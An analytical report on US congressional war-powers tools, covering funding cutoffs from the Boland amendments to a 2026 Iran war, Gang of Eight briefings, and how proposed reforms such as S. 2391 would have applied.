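President Reagan wanted to keep supporting the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Congress restricted this support through a series of limits sponsored by Edward Boland, a Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the House Intelligence Committee. The first, which the House adopted 411 to 0 in December 1982, barred the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money for the purpose of overthrowing the Nicaraguan government. The administration said its purpose was to stop weapons from reaching rebels in El Salvador, and it continued to help the contras.

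A year later Congress capped the aid at $24 million. In October 1984 it banned military support altogether for the fiscal year, and the ban no longer depended on the administration's stated aims. According to the Congressional Research Service, it covered spending "for the purpose or which would have the effect of supporting, directly or indirectly," military operations in Nicaragua. After 28 February 1985 Reagan could spend up to $14 million if he reported why it was needed and Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, so the ban would continue if Congress did nothing.

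The ban applied to the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities". Staff at the National Security Council, the president's advisory body on foreign policy, took over supplying the contras. Oliver North, a marine officer on the staff, helped direct money from Saudi Arabia and private donors to the contras. He also diverted profits to them from secret sales of American weapons to Iran. Defenders of the operation argued that the council was not an intelligence agency, and that a ban on public funds did not cover money from foreign governments and private citizens.

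Attorney General Edwin Meese, who later served on the National War Powers Commission, disclosed the diversion in November 1986. Prosecutors won convictions for offenses such as obstructing Congress and destroying documents, but not for breaking the spending ban. An appeals court later set aside North's convictions.

Outside money could support the contras because they were a fairly small guerrilla force. A president could not easily use it to pay for an American air campaign, since the planes, crews and fuel all depend on appropriations. Outside money is more useful for a war fought by foreign forces. Section 108 would do little to prevent such funding, because it covers only activity by American forces and money made available under a law.

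### Kosovo in 1999

Congress considered cutting off funds for the Kosovo war, then funded it. On 24 March 1999 Clinton and the NATO allies began bombing Yugoslavia over its violence against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, then a Yugoslav province. The day before, the Senate had passed a resolution supporting air strikes. On 28 April the House held four votes on the campaign.

| Proposal | For | Against |
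|---|---|---|
| Ban money for ground troops unless Congress authorizes them | 249 | 180 |
| Direct the president to withdraw American forces | 139 | 290 |
| Declare war | 2 | 427 |
| Support the air campaign, as the Senate had | 213 | 213 |

The ban on ground troops did not become law. On 6 May the House voted 301 to 117 against a similar proposal, which would have barred the use of money in a new spending bill for a ground invasion. Two weeks later Congress sent Clinton a different bill with billions of dollars for the operation. The 60-day limit in the War Powers Resolution expired on 25 May, but he continued bombing until Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw from Kosovo in June.

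Justice Department lawyers later argued that Congress had authorized the campaign by funding it. Talking Points Memo's *Democrats Sound Alarm About Trump Effort to Obtain Backdoor War Authorization* reports that the lawyers described the new money as "authorization for continuing hostilities," and that some Democrats feared the same argument would be made about money for the Iran war. Under the War Powers Resolution, a spending law counts as an authorization only if it specifically states that it is one. The Supreme Court has never decided whether a president can rely on a spending law without such a statement.

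The votes show how hard it is for members to withhold money from troops who are already fighting. A standing ban on funding unauthorized wars would have put members under the same pressure when they voted on whether to authorize this one. On 28 April, they could oppose the campaign knowing that it would probably continue. If a tie had cut off its funding, at least one of them might have voted to authorize it.

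### What past bans suggest about a standing ban

Congress wrote each of these bans for a known conflict, so members could name the country, choose a date and decide which activities to exempt. The Indochina ban took effect 45 days after Nixon signed it, and the Somalia ban took effect 140 days after Clinton signed it. The Indochina ban clearly covered the bombing of Cambodia because it barred combat over that country. The 2021 bill would apply one general rule to every future conflict, so a president's lawyers could dispute whether the ban applied at all. Such disputes can arise even when Congress has named the country, as they did over the Boland amendments.

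Past bans also needed a president's signature or enough votes to override his veto, so Congress rarely passed one until the president had accepted a compromise or already planned to withdraw. That makes past bans a biased sample. A standing ban, once enacted, would not need a new signature or override for each war, but a president who had not agreed to its terms for a particular war might be more willing to defy it.

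None of the cutoffs that became law took effect in the middle of a major ground war. The 2021 ban could take effect during one, 20 days after an attack, if Congress had not voted in time. Officials would then have to decide whether to stop paying for troops in combat, and the president might tell them that the Constitution required him to continue. Officials obeyed the cutoff in August 1973, but that is limited evidence of what officials would do during a major ground war.

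The strongest evidence for a standing ban would be wars that presidents chose not to start, but these are hard to identify. The 1973 ban on future hostilities in Indochina may have helped prevent one, but Ford fought over the *Mayaguez* while it was in force. In 1976, Congress also permanently banned military aid to the factions in Angola's civil war unless it expressly authorized the aid. It repealed the ban in 1985, and the Reagan administration began sending weapons to Angolan rebels the next year. The ban covered only one country, and a president who wanted to intervene there had to persuade Congress to lift it first.

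## How small consulting groups have worked in practice

Congress has never created the consultation committee proposed in 2008 and 2014. The nearest working equivalent is the Gang of Eight, which consists of the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chairman and senior minority member of each house's intelligence committee. Like the proposed committee of 20, it gives each party half the seats regardless of who controls Congress, and it cannot approve or forbid anything.

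A small consulting group can influence a decision only if its members hear of it before it is final, can get expert help in judging it, and can object in a way that has consequences for the president. Its influence also depends on whether being told silences its members, since a member who has to keep a secret may be less able to oppose the president than one who has only read the newspapers.

### The covert action law

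The Gang of Eight grew out of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in April 1980. President Carter did not tell the intelligence committees about the mission beforehand because he feared a leak. Most members reportedly understood his reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. But Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, thought Carter's silence reflected distrust of the committees. He suggested that future administrations could tell fewer members, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Congress put that idea into law later that year.

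The law applies to covert actions, which the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines as attempts to influence conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The president must find that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security, normally in writing before it starts. He can report this finding in three ways:

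- Ordinarily, he reports it to both intelligence committees before the action begins.
- If "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" make it essential to limit access, he can tell only the eight beforehand, and must give them written reasons.
- If he tells nobody beforehand, he must later inform both full committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he waited.

When the president tells only the eight about a finding, he must tell the other committee members that he has done so and give them a general description of it. Within 180 days he must either show them the finding or give the eight new reasons for withholding it, and he can renew the restriction this way indefinitely. Congress added the 180-day rule in 2010. The House Intelligence Committee had wanted to let the committees decide when to limit notice, but the White House warned that the president's advisers would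 recommend a veto.

The Gang of Eight cannot stop a covert action. Senator Howard Baker secured a provision in the 1980 legislation making clear that Congress had no power of approval. Another section bars spending on a covert action until the president has issued a finding. This resembles the automatic funding cutoff in the 2021 bill, except that the president can lift this bar by signing a finding.

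The eight members have some influence over money. The CIA usually pays for a new covert action from a reserve that Congress refills each year, and the members could urge the intelligence committees not to refill it. To make that case, they would have to tell the committees what the money was for.

It is unclear whether members of the Gang of Eight may share what they learn with committee colleagues. Representative Jane Harman complained in 2006 that they "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel, or even discuss the issues" with those colleagues. But the Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* reports that the ban on sharing seems to be more a convention than a requirement. The senators who sponsored the 1980 provision expected the eight to decide when to inform the full committees, under procedures that the committees would write.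 The committees' published rules do not appear to include such procedures. According to members who took part, the executive branch insisted on whatever procedures do exist. The officials whom the group is supposed to question have therefore largely set the terms of its briefings.

The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) notes that the eight also hear about especially sensitive intelligence activities other than covert action, although no statute provides for this. A smaller Gang of Four, the leaders of the two intelligence committees, exists only by custom. Its members get oral briefings with no written record or notetaking, according to the Congressional Research Service (2019).

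The covert action law excludes traditional military activities, so a president who tells the Gang of Eight about an openly acknowledged air strike is following custom and the War Powers Resolution's vaguer duty to consult "Congress".

### The Libya briefing of 1986

President Reagan's briefing on the Libya raid of 14 April 1986 shows how such a meeting can work at very short notice, although it included leaders from outside the eight, such as Lugar. It began at 4 p.m., when the bombers were already in the air and about three hours from their targets. Lugar told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the meeting lasted two and a half hours and included a full briefing and a detailed conversation with Reagan. It must have ended at about 6:30, half an hour before the attack.

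Lugar accepted this as consultation because Reagan could still have recalled the planes, while acknowledging that some commentators disagreed. Reagan had already given the order, so anyone who objected had to persuade him to abandon an attack in progress, and nobody knows whether that would have worked. The leaders also had time to seek advice only from the officials in the room. Secrecy restricted them little, because the raid became public within hours and they could then criticize it freely.

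### The surveillance program and Rockefeller's letter

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorized the National Security Agency to eavesdrop on the international communications of people in the United States without court orders. Only a few congressional leaders received briefings on the program. One was Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia, who became the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee in January 2003, according to UPI (2005). He had his first briefing on 17 July of that year, when the program was well over a year old.

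Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney by hand the same day. Media Matters (2006) quotes the letter, in which he said that the activities raised "profound oversight issues" and that he was neither a technician nor an attorney. Because he could not consult staff or counsel, he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse, these activities". He was objecting that he could not find out whether the program was legal, not claiming that it was illegal. According to Talking Points Memo, he could not discuss it even with other senators on his own committee. EFF, a digital rights group, quotes the journalist James Risen as finding no evidence that Cheney ever replied.

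The program continued, and Rockefeller kept his objection secret for 29 months. He released the letter in December 2005, after the program had become public and Bush was defending it. The president and his advisers suggested that Congress had thoroughly vetted the program through the briefings, but some of the Democrats involved said they had never approved it, as Shrader reported for the Associated Press.

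Michael Hayden, who had briefed Rockefeller while he was director of the agency, said in February 2006 that he "never left the room believing we had to do anything differently". This could be literally true, because Rockefeller wrote his letter after the meeting. Hayden's remark also suggests that a member's written refusal to endorse a program made little difference to the people running it.

Republicans blamed Rockefeller. Pat Roberts, the committee's chairman, said that senators had significant tools for influencing the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools" (The Washington Times, 2005). In a later interview, Cheney called the message "a bit of a CYA letter", meaning that Rockefeller had written it to protect himself. He also claimed that everyone at the crucial meetings had "signed up" to the program (The Hill, *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection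 A ‘CYA’*).

Roberts had a point, since Rockefeller could have complained to the president or voted against the agency's budget. But one vote would have achieved little, and to win others he would have had to explain his reasons to colleagues who were not supposed to know about the program. Cheney may have been right about Rockefeller's motive, but the letter, written at the time, shows that at least one of the members Cheney counted as supporters had withheld his endorsement.

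The administration's decision to restrict the briefings at all was also questionable. Dennis Blair, President Obama's first director of national intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee before his confirmation that the program was not a covert action. In his view, the limited procedure should therefore not have applied, as the Federation of American Scientists reported. If he was right, both intelligence committees should have received the information, and Rockefeller could have discussed it with his colleagues.

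### The Venezuela raid

On 3 January 2026 American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The Gang of Eight received no briefing before the raid, according to an ABC News report in WHEE's *Republicans largely back Trump on Venezuela action, Democrats decry it as unjustified*. One source said that the Defense Department notified congressional staff after the operation started. Even the Republican leaders had no warning. Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that Secretary of State Marco Rubio first called him at 4 a.m., and Senate Majority Leader John Thune confirmed that he had not known in advance, Deseret News reported.

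Rubio called the raid a "trigger-based mission" that depended on conditions being right on a particular night. He said he could not call members to tell them it might happen sometime in the next 15 days, according to The Washington Times (2026). President Trump's reason was that Congress "has a tendency to leak". Johnson argued that just assembling the eight during the December holiday would have "set off alerts".

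These are good reasons to conceal the date of a raid, but weaker reasons to conceal that a raid was an option. When Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, pointed out that forces had rehearsed the operation for months, Rubio replied that one purpose of a rehearsal is to find out whether a plan is feasible enough to offer the president, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio says Maduro capture was ‘trigger-based operation’*. That explains why officials might say nothing at first, but not why they still said nothing once they were watching the conditions each night.

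Semafor reported that, by Rubio's count, cabinet secretaries had briefed skeptical Republicans on the subject 23 times in four months. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said that Rubio and Pete Hegseth, the head of the Defense Department, had assured senators a few weeks earlier that the campaign was not about regime change. Frequent meetings are of limited use if officials do not disclose the decision they are considering.

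The administration described the raid as a law enforcement operation with military support. Tom Cotton, the Senate Intelligence Committee chairman and one of the eight, agreed that the executive branch did not have to notify Congress every time it made an arrest. Michael Glennon, a law professor at Tufts University, told PolitiFact that the covert action law did not apply either, because the United States never meant to hide its role (Jacobson 2026). Jacobson concluded that the lack of notice might have violated the War Powers Resolution's duty to consult.

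The eight finally had a briefing on 5 January, along with the leaders of the armed services and foreign affairs committees. By then, criticism had come from both parties. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, wrote that Congress should have heard about the operation earlier, according to The Daily Signal.

Rubio's private calls after the raid may have helped the administration more than that meeting did. Mike Lee, a sponsor of the National Security Powers Act of 2021, had publicly asked what could justify the attack without a vote of Congress. Less than two hours later, Lee said that Rubio had called him and that the action probably fell within the president's power to protect American personnel from attack. Those personnel were in danger because the president had sent them to arrest Maduro. By that reasoning, a president could meet the self-defense exception in Lee's bill by starting an operation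 that puts American personnel in danger.

### The first strikes on Iran

Eight weeks later the administration gave the group more warning. Rubio briefed the eight for an hour on Tuesday 24 February, according to an NPR report carried by KIOS, *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026). Johnson said they heard "in detail" that military action might become necessary. Rubio then phoned the members shortly before the attack and reached seven of them. American and Israeli strikes began early on Saturday 28 February. The armed services committees, which oversee the forces involved, were told only after the strikes began.

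The Tuesday briefing was the earliest warning in any of these cases. It also weakens the argument that officials cannot tell leaders about an attack that may never happen. If Trump had not yet made up his mind, the members had four days to influence him. Some urged the White House at the meeting to make its case in public, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Таємні розмови про Іран*, which relayed reports by CNN and CBS. But CNN's sources said that the members given advance notice did not get a full explanation of the legal basis for the strikes. The later telephone calls were plainly notification, since the attack was about to start.

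Expert help came only after the bombing of Iran began. Staff from several national security committees received a briefing the next day, Sunday 1 March, according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Who Have Been Briefed On Iran Say They've Still Not Seen* (2026). The Gang of Eight met officials again on Monday.

The Democrats in the group still spoke out after the briefings. Trump had said he was eliminating imminent threats, but Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, said that in two briefings he had seen "zero evidence" of an imminent attack on the United States. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also denied that there had been such a threat. Because both men had heard the classified case, their denials carried more weight than those of other critics. Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, was more cautious. He would not discuss a classified briefing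 but said he had left it with more questions than he had going in.

Unlike Rockefeller, Jeffries and Warner were dealing with a public war, so they could dispute the president's stated reason for it without revealing that it existed. Before the bombing began, though, they could not have warned the public about what they had heard without exposing a possible military operation.

### Secrecy and political cover

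Supporters say small groups protect secrets, let a president reach Congress quickly, and give him one known set of people to call. The record supports the claim about speed, since Rubio reached seven leaders by telephone just before a major attack. It also gives some support to the claim about secrecy, because Rockefeller kept the surveillance program secret for more than two years despite his strong doubts about it. Having a known set of people to call is useful only if the president calls all of them. In June 2025, according to Jacobson, the administration told Republicans but not Democrats that it was about to bomb Iranian nuclear sites.

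Supporters can also argue that the known cases make the group look weaker than it is. If a president dropped a covert plan because the eight objected, the public would probably never hear about either. The Congressional Research Service notes that some observers expect an administration to think carefully before going ahead without the members' agreement. The Service could not establish how often presidents had followed the notice rules, or whether the eight had ever decided to inform the full committees.

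Critics say these meetings give a president political cover while giving Congress no control. Bush's advisers used the surveillance briefings this way, and the Trump administration did something similar over Iran. On the day the strikes began, as members complained that Congress had not approved them, press secretary Karoline Leavitt announced that Rubio had called the Gang of Eight, according to Mediaite's *WH Says ‘Gang of Eight’ Was Notified Ahead of US-Israeli Strikes*. A telephone call is not approval, but it lets a president say he did not ignore Congress. This cover is much more effective when the members cannot contradict him. Jeffries and Warner could do so within three days, while Rockefeller waited until the surveillance program became public.

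The members' power comes mainly from their other offices. *After Good Faith* (Curlee 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in the November election. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, the Gang of Eight will still have four members from each party, but Democrats will chair the committees that can summon officials and hold up money. An administration may find it harder to dismiss an objection that it could have ignored in February 2026.

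### What a staff and regular meetings would change

A permanent staff would have been most useful to Rockefeller, because he needed a lawyer and an engineer who had security clearances and did not work for the administration. The commission's draft promised a staff with access to all relevant intelligence. Staff could also compare what officials said at successive meetings, which might have helped senators test the assurances they received about Venezuela. But the Kaine-McCain bill would let congressional leaders choose not to appoint any staff. Either version would also depend on the administration being willing to share information, and past administrations have been able to restrict even notetaking.

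Regular meetings would help most when a conflict builds slowly. The Venezuela raid took months to prepare. A committee that met monthly could have asked whether a raid was among the options, and officials could have answered without giving a date. A scheduled meeting would also be less likely to set off the alerts that Johnson feared. The 20-member committee would include the leaders of the armed services committees, who heard about the Iran strikes too late to advise on them.

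Neither change would fix the gaps in the duty to consult. The 2008 and 2014 proposals would probably not have required Trump to consult the committee specifically about the Venezuela raid, because he could have expected it to last less than a week and because both exempt actions to prevent crime abroad. The one-week threshold would also have exempted a short strike like the one on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In both cases, the committee could have counted on no more than a general discussion at a regular meeting, and the 2008 draft only encourages such meetings.

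Staff and meetings would not give an objection more force either. The leaders at the Libya briefing had two and a half hours with the president, but the decision remained his. A larger group might also receive less information, because a president who does not trust eight members with a secret is unlikely to trust 20 members and their staff. Both proposals would let him cite secrecy to delay consultation until three days after the fighting starts, by which time an operation like the Venezuela raid, which ended within hours, would be over.

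## The Iran war of 2026 as a test of each design

The war with Iran lasted far longer than the Venezuela raid, so it tests the deadlines and votes in each proposal as well as the duty to consult. American and Israeli forces attacked on 28 February 2026, and American forces were still striking Iran in November. Congress never authorized the war but voted more than a dozen times on whether to end it. In June both houses directed Trump to stop, but he continued the war.

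### The first 60 days

Opponents of the war forced votes in both houses in the first week of March and narrowly lost both. According to Just Security's *Iran, War Powers, and the Power of the Purse* (2026), 47 senators voted to end the war, which cost about $11 billion in its first four days.

The administration filed the 48-hour report that the 1973 law requires. The law's 60-day period, counted from the report's due date of 2 March, ended on 1 May, or on 31 May if Trump certified that he needed longer to withdraw safely. A ceasefire began on 7 April. The administration sent Congress another report at the 60-day mark, acknowledging that hostilities had begun on 28 February. Tess Bridgeman, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, told a seminar for congressional staff on 29 May that presidents of both parties have usually avoided admitting that hostilities have begun.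 Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* summarizes the discussion.

The administration argued that the ceasefire had ended the hostilities, so Trump had met the deadline with 24 days to spare. This is a reasonable account of the bombing, because the law requires a president to end the use of force and he had stopped the main campaign. The argument is harder to apply to the military operations that continued. The Navy was blockading Iranian ports, it had briefly tried to help commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz in an operation called Project Freedom, and American forces were carrying out strikes that officials called defensive.

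The administration did not publish its reasoning on these operations. Brian Finucane, the other speaker, thought it might argue that threatening force does not count as hostilities, or that returning Iranian fire does not. A 1980 Justice Department opinion gives the second argument some support. It suggested that strictly defensive action might not "introduce" forces into hostilities. The Biden administration had used that theory during its campaign against the Houthis in Yemen.

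Finucane found neither argument convincing. The Supreme Court had treated a blockade as an act of war in the Civil War *Prize Cases*, and Justice Department lawyers took the same view during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Bridgeman thought the clock had never stopped, since the two sides were still exchanging fire and large American forces remained in the region. Their case is stronger on the blockade than on the troops' presence, because stopping another country's trade by force goes well beyond stationing troops nearby.

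### The June resolution

Support for ending the war grew after the deadline passed. On 8 May, *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) argued that the law's relevance was "just beginning". On 19 May, the Senate voted 50 to 47 to move a joint resolution for withdrawal out of committee, which was only the first step toward passing it (Anderson, 2026, *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*).

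The House passed concurrent resolution H.Con.Res. 86 in June, and the Senate adopted it on the 23rd. The four Republican senators who joined most Democrats were Bill Cassidy, Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski and Rand Paul, according to Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*. It was the first time both houses had used the 1973 law's concurrent resolution to order a president to withdraw. Trump berated Republican senators at a closed-door lunch the next day, and a separate effort to restrict him then failed, according to the Associated Press report *Senate Republicans block latest Democratic effort to end the war in Iran*, carried by WFTV. The joint resolution from May also stalled.

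That left Congress with the weaker of its two measures. Trump could not veto the concurrent resolution, but under *Chadha* it probably could not bind him either. The White House disputed its validity, as earlier administrations of both parties would have done. *Senate Kills House-Passed Resolution To End Iran War As Tillis Flips* (Frudd, 2026) reports that the administration has also argued that the entire 1973 law is unconstitutional.

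Bridgeman and Finucane conceded in Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump’s Iran War and Prevent the Next One* that the Supreme Court was unlikely to give resolutions like H.Con.Res. 86 legal force soon. They thought the resolution still mattered because it made the will of Congress explicit. In a 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against that will, and courts still use his framework. The resolution would therefore help someone suing Trump, but only if a court agreed to hear the case.

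### The claim of a new war

In July Trump declared the ceasefire over, reinstated the blockade and resumed bombing. His administration appeared to treat the new strikes as separate hostilities with their own 60-day clock. Bridgeman and Finucane inferred this position from the administration's conduct and called it "salami-slicing", a method presidents of both parties had used before.

The 1973 law does not specify how long a pause must last before renewed fighting counts as new. Some pauses must be long enough, since nobody would count wars against the same country in different decades as one. Trump could also point out that he had to reinstate the blockade, which suggests it had stopped for a time. But the pause lasted about three months, the enemy and the dispute were the same, and in the critics' view the blockade had already carried the first round of hostilities past the deadline. If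 such a pause restarts the clock, a president can fight indefinitely by stopping every few weeks.

Even a new clock would have run out before the end of the year. Fighting was intensifying by 23 July, according to CBS News' *House again rebukes Trump on Iran, approving resolution to limit war powers*. A clock for an attack that day would have expired on 23 September, or 23 October with the extension for a safe withdrawal. *Senate rejects measure restricting Trump’s authority to launch further Iran strikes* (Weiss, 2026) reported that American forces struck Qeshm Island in early November and that Washington called those strikes defensive. If defensive strikes never start a clock and each return to bombing starts a new one, the limit has almost no effect.

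Congress kept voting, with these results:

| Date in 2026 | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Senate and House, to end the war | Both failed, with 47 senators in favor |
| 19 May | Senate, to take up a joint resolution | Passed, 50–47 |
| By 29 May | House, concurrent resolution | Failed on a tie |
| June | House, H.Con.Res. 86 | Passed |
| 23 June | Senate, H.Con.Res. 86 | Passed |
| 23 July | House, a second concurrent resolution | Passed, 214–208 |
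| September | House, H.Con.Res. 93 | Passed, 220–204 by Frudd's count |
| 24 September | Senate, a House-passed resolution | Failed, 49–50 |
| 19 November | Senate, H.Con.Res. 93 | Failed, 48–51 |

The November vote came 16 days after elections in which the Republicans lost both houses. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had supported the September resolution, voted no. He told CBS News (*Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*) that this one "doesn't go to the president, so it's just a statement from Congress." He said he was turning to the funding process instead.

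Lebanon 24 (2026), summarizing an analysis from the website War on the Rocks, counts 39 resolutions of this kind on Iran, of which 15 reached a vote. Members have introduced 89 such resolutions on all conflicts since *Chadha*, so Iran accounts for more than two-fifths.

### Money and lawsuits

The administration asked Congress for extra money in July. NIAC, an Iranian American advocacy group, put the request at $87 billion, including $21 billion to replace munitions, $17.3 billion for operations and $12.1 billion for classified programs. By December the reported figure was about $70 billion.

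Opponents had more power over this request than over the war itself. A funding bill needs 60 votes in the Senate if opponents filibuster, so the 47 senators who voted against the war in March could have blocked one. Just Security's March article also warned that executive branch lawyers might treat unconditional funding as authorization for the war, as they had with Kosovo.

After the election, Democrats focused on the 11 December deadline for government funding. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, planned an amendment barring money for combat against Iran unless Congress authorized it. He modeled the amendment on the 1973 Cambodia cutoff, according to Common Dreams' *'Promises to End the War Are a Lie,' Says Critic* (2026). On 1 December, Tammy Duckworth, Tim Kaine and Jeff Merkley announced a more detailed version (Currie, *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding*,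 2026).

The Democrats' amendment would ban spending on offensive operations and expressly count the blockade as a use of force. It would still allow spending on defending American forces, helping allies against Iranian attacks under existing authority, intelligence work, and evacuating Americans. The defense secretary would have to report every 45 days on how the war had affected military readiness, according to Truthout's *Democrats Unveil Language to Cut Off Funding for “Offensive” Strikes on Iran*.

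Exceptions to a funding cutoff are hard to write. In *Democrats' Plan to End Funding for Iran War* (Kelly 2026), Damian Murphy of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, said Congress needed wording an administration "can't drive a truck through". Jamal Abdi, NIAC's president, argued that the cutoff should cover the blockade. If the blockade stayed, he said, Iran would challenge it, Trump would order "defensive" strikes, and the war would grow under the exception. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wanted the wording on blockades "finely tuned" because the United States sometimes needs them.

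In return, Duckworth was open to $48 billion, the Pentagon's estimate of the war's cost, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats push plan to condition supplemental defense funds* (2026). Collins, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, said she would consider reasonable limits on offensive operations in the supplemental request but had not seen the text. Democrats disagreed about risking a government shutdown. Mark Kelly of Arizona warned against ending the war in a way that left the country worse off, and on 4 December the party still had no settled position, as Common Dreams' *Critics Warn Against Democrats Feigning Opposition to Trump’s Iran War* (2026) shows.

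Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, pointed out that even with their incoming majorities, Democrats would lack the votes to defeat a filibuster alone or to override a veto. They would still need to attach a ban to a bill that Trump wanted enough to sign.

A lawsuit would avoid the veto, but the plaintiff would have to establish standing. The Brookings speakers agreed that service members had the strongest claim. Bridgeman thought the administration had made a judge's task easier by admitting when hostilities began, since the court could accept that date without defining "hostilities." Gregory Meeks, a New York Democrat, and Larson proposed legislation that would let Congress sue as an institution. Trump could veto that legislation too, although Scott Anderson, who led the seminar, suggested that Congress might authorize a suit by concurrent resolution.

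### The same dates under the three designs

The table gives the dates that would have applied if the original text of each proposal had already been law and Trump had ordered the attack on the day it began. In the last column, "emergency" means the attack qualified as a response to a sudden attack or an immediate threat.

| | Commission's draft of 2008 | Kaine-McCain bill of 2014 | S. 2391 of 2021 |
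|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Before the attack, or by 3 March if secrecy prevented it | Same, unless an exception applied | No duty |
| First report | Classified report to the committee | Classified report to the committee by 3 March at the latest, unless an exception applied | Before the attack; in an emergency, notice by 2 March and a full report by 7 March |
| Vote | By 30 March (Baker), or between 11 and 23 April (Fisher) | Resolution introduced by 30 March and out of committee by 6 April; no date for a vote | Before the attack; in an emergency, by 20 March |
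| Stop | None | None | Before it starts; in an emergency, by 20 March, or 30 March for a safe withdrawal |
| Votes needed to continue | None; 34 senators or 146 representatives to sustain a veto | Same | 218 representatives, and 60 senators if opponents filibuster |

Under the 2008 draft, Trump could have delayed consultation for only a week by describing the attack as preventing an imminent one. The duty to consult would then have begun by 8 March, and the vote might have come about a week later than the table shows. His talks with the Gang of Eight before the attack would not have met this duty, because the committee has 20 members.

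Congress would not have voted until after the ceasefire on Fisher's reading, but would have voted eight days before it on Baker's. Members also had no vote until the fighting was well under way in Berman's 2009 hypothetical, in which a short strike grew into a longer war.

The 2014 bill, sponsored by Kaine, who led the effort to end this war, might not have required Trump to consult anyone about it. The bill's exception for preventing imminent attacks has no time limit, and Trump had claimed to be eliminating imminent threats. Leading Democrats disputed that claim, but the bill designates no one to settle the question. If no exception applied, the committee's next meeting would have been due by 28 April, three weeks after the ceasefire.

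S. 2391 treats offensive and defensive force differently, so the result depends on whether the United States faced a sudden attack or a specific, immediate threat. If it did not, Trump would have needed a law authorizing the war before 28 February, and without one the spending ban would have applied from the start of the bombing. If it did, he would have had until 20 March, 18 days before the ceasefire, to get that law.

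### What the votes suggest about the outcome

The texts determine those dates, but not how members would have voted or whether Trump would have complied. In March only 47 senators voted to end the war, so the Senate might well have passed the resolution of approval in the 2008 draft. But some of the other senators might have refused to vote for it, because opposing withdrawal is easier than endorsing a war, as the House showed over Kosovo.

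The single early vote could have hurt the war's opponents. They lost in March and won in June, but the 2008 draft guarantees a vote on disapproval only if approval has failed. If Congress had approved the war in March, opponents would have had to get floor time for a new measure through ordinary procedure. Both the 2008 and 2014 proposals would also have repealed the concurrent resolution procedure that produced the June result. Even if approval had failed, the rest of the process would probably not have stopped the war. No Senate vote with a known count produced more than 50 votes against Trump, and overriding a veto takes 67 if every senator votes.

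The Senate bill of 2021 would instead have required the war's supporters to win a vote authorizing it. With 47 senators opposed, at most 53 could have voted for authorization, seven short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, so the Senate could have stopped the war. The House version bars filibusters on an authorization, so 51 votes would have been enough, and the same Senate could have allowed the war to continue. Supporters would also have needed 218 votes in the House, where the margin in March was narrow.

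It is uncertain whether Trump would have obeyed a stricter law. He ignored the June resolution, and his administration, which calls the 1973 law unconstitutional, would probably have said the same of a stricter one. A spending ban would also have applied to the Pentagon officials who paid for the bombing, but a claim of self-defense would have given him 20 days. Trump might also have planned a shorter campaign to fit the deadline, or asked Congress first.

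### Whether a second clock would still have helped

The claim that July brought a new war would have helped Trump much less under the 2008 draft, which has no deadline to restart. He would have had a reason to argue that it was all one war, because a new conflict lasting more than a week would have required another classified report and another vote on approval, while a continuing conflict would have required only further consultation.

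Trump might still have avoided the committee by pausing before each seventh day and calling each round of strikes separate, because Baker and Christopher never settled whether a series of brief strikes counted as one operation. The bombing from 28 February to 7 April ran too long for that argument, but the later strikes might have been short enough.

The 2014 bill leaves a similar loophole. Its approval resolution would have become law and authorized force for the conflict described in the president's report of a particular date. If Congress had approved the war in April, Trump could have said that the July attacks were part of the same conflict and needed no new vote. His opponents would then have had to argue that the attacks were a new war.

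Under S. 2391, claiming a new start would not have given the president 20 more days for an offensive campaign, because the bill requires advance authorization for every offensive action. The claim could have helped him only if Iran had attacked again or was about to, and the bill's definition of hostilities covers intermittent force. The bill improves on the 1973 law here, but it still has no explicit rule on when a pause separates one action from the next.

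Iranian attacks in the region continued into November. Kuwait and Bahrain intercepted missiles or drones that Tehran said were aimed at American air defenses. As long as American forces stayed within range, a president could argue that each attack entitled him to another 20 days of self-defense. The definition also refers to the use of lethal or potentially lethal force, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers a blockade that ships obey without a shot being fired. The Duckworth amendment would remove that doubt for Iran by naming the blockade.

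### Reforms proposed during the war

Bridgeman and Finucane proposed that Congress first ban money for further unauthorized fighting with Iran in any available bill, and later pass a general reform based on S. 2391 and its House counterpart. They wanted to keep the automatic funding cutoff and the definition of hostilities, but thought the bills needed some updating after Trump's second-term wars.

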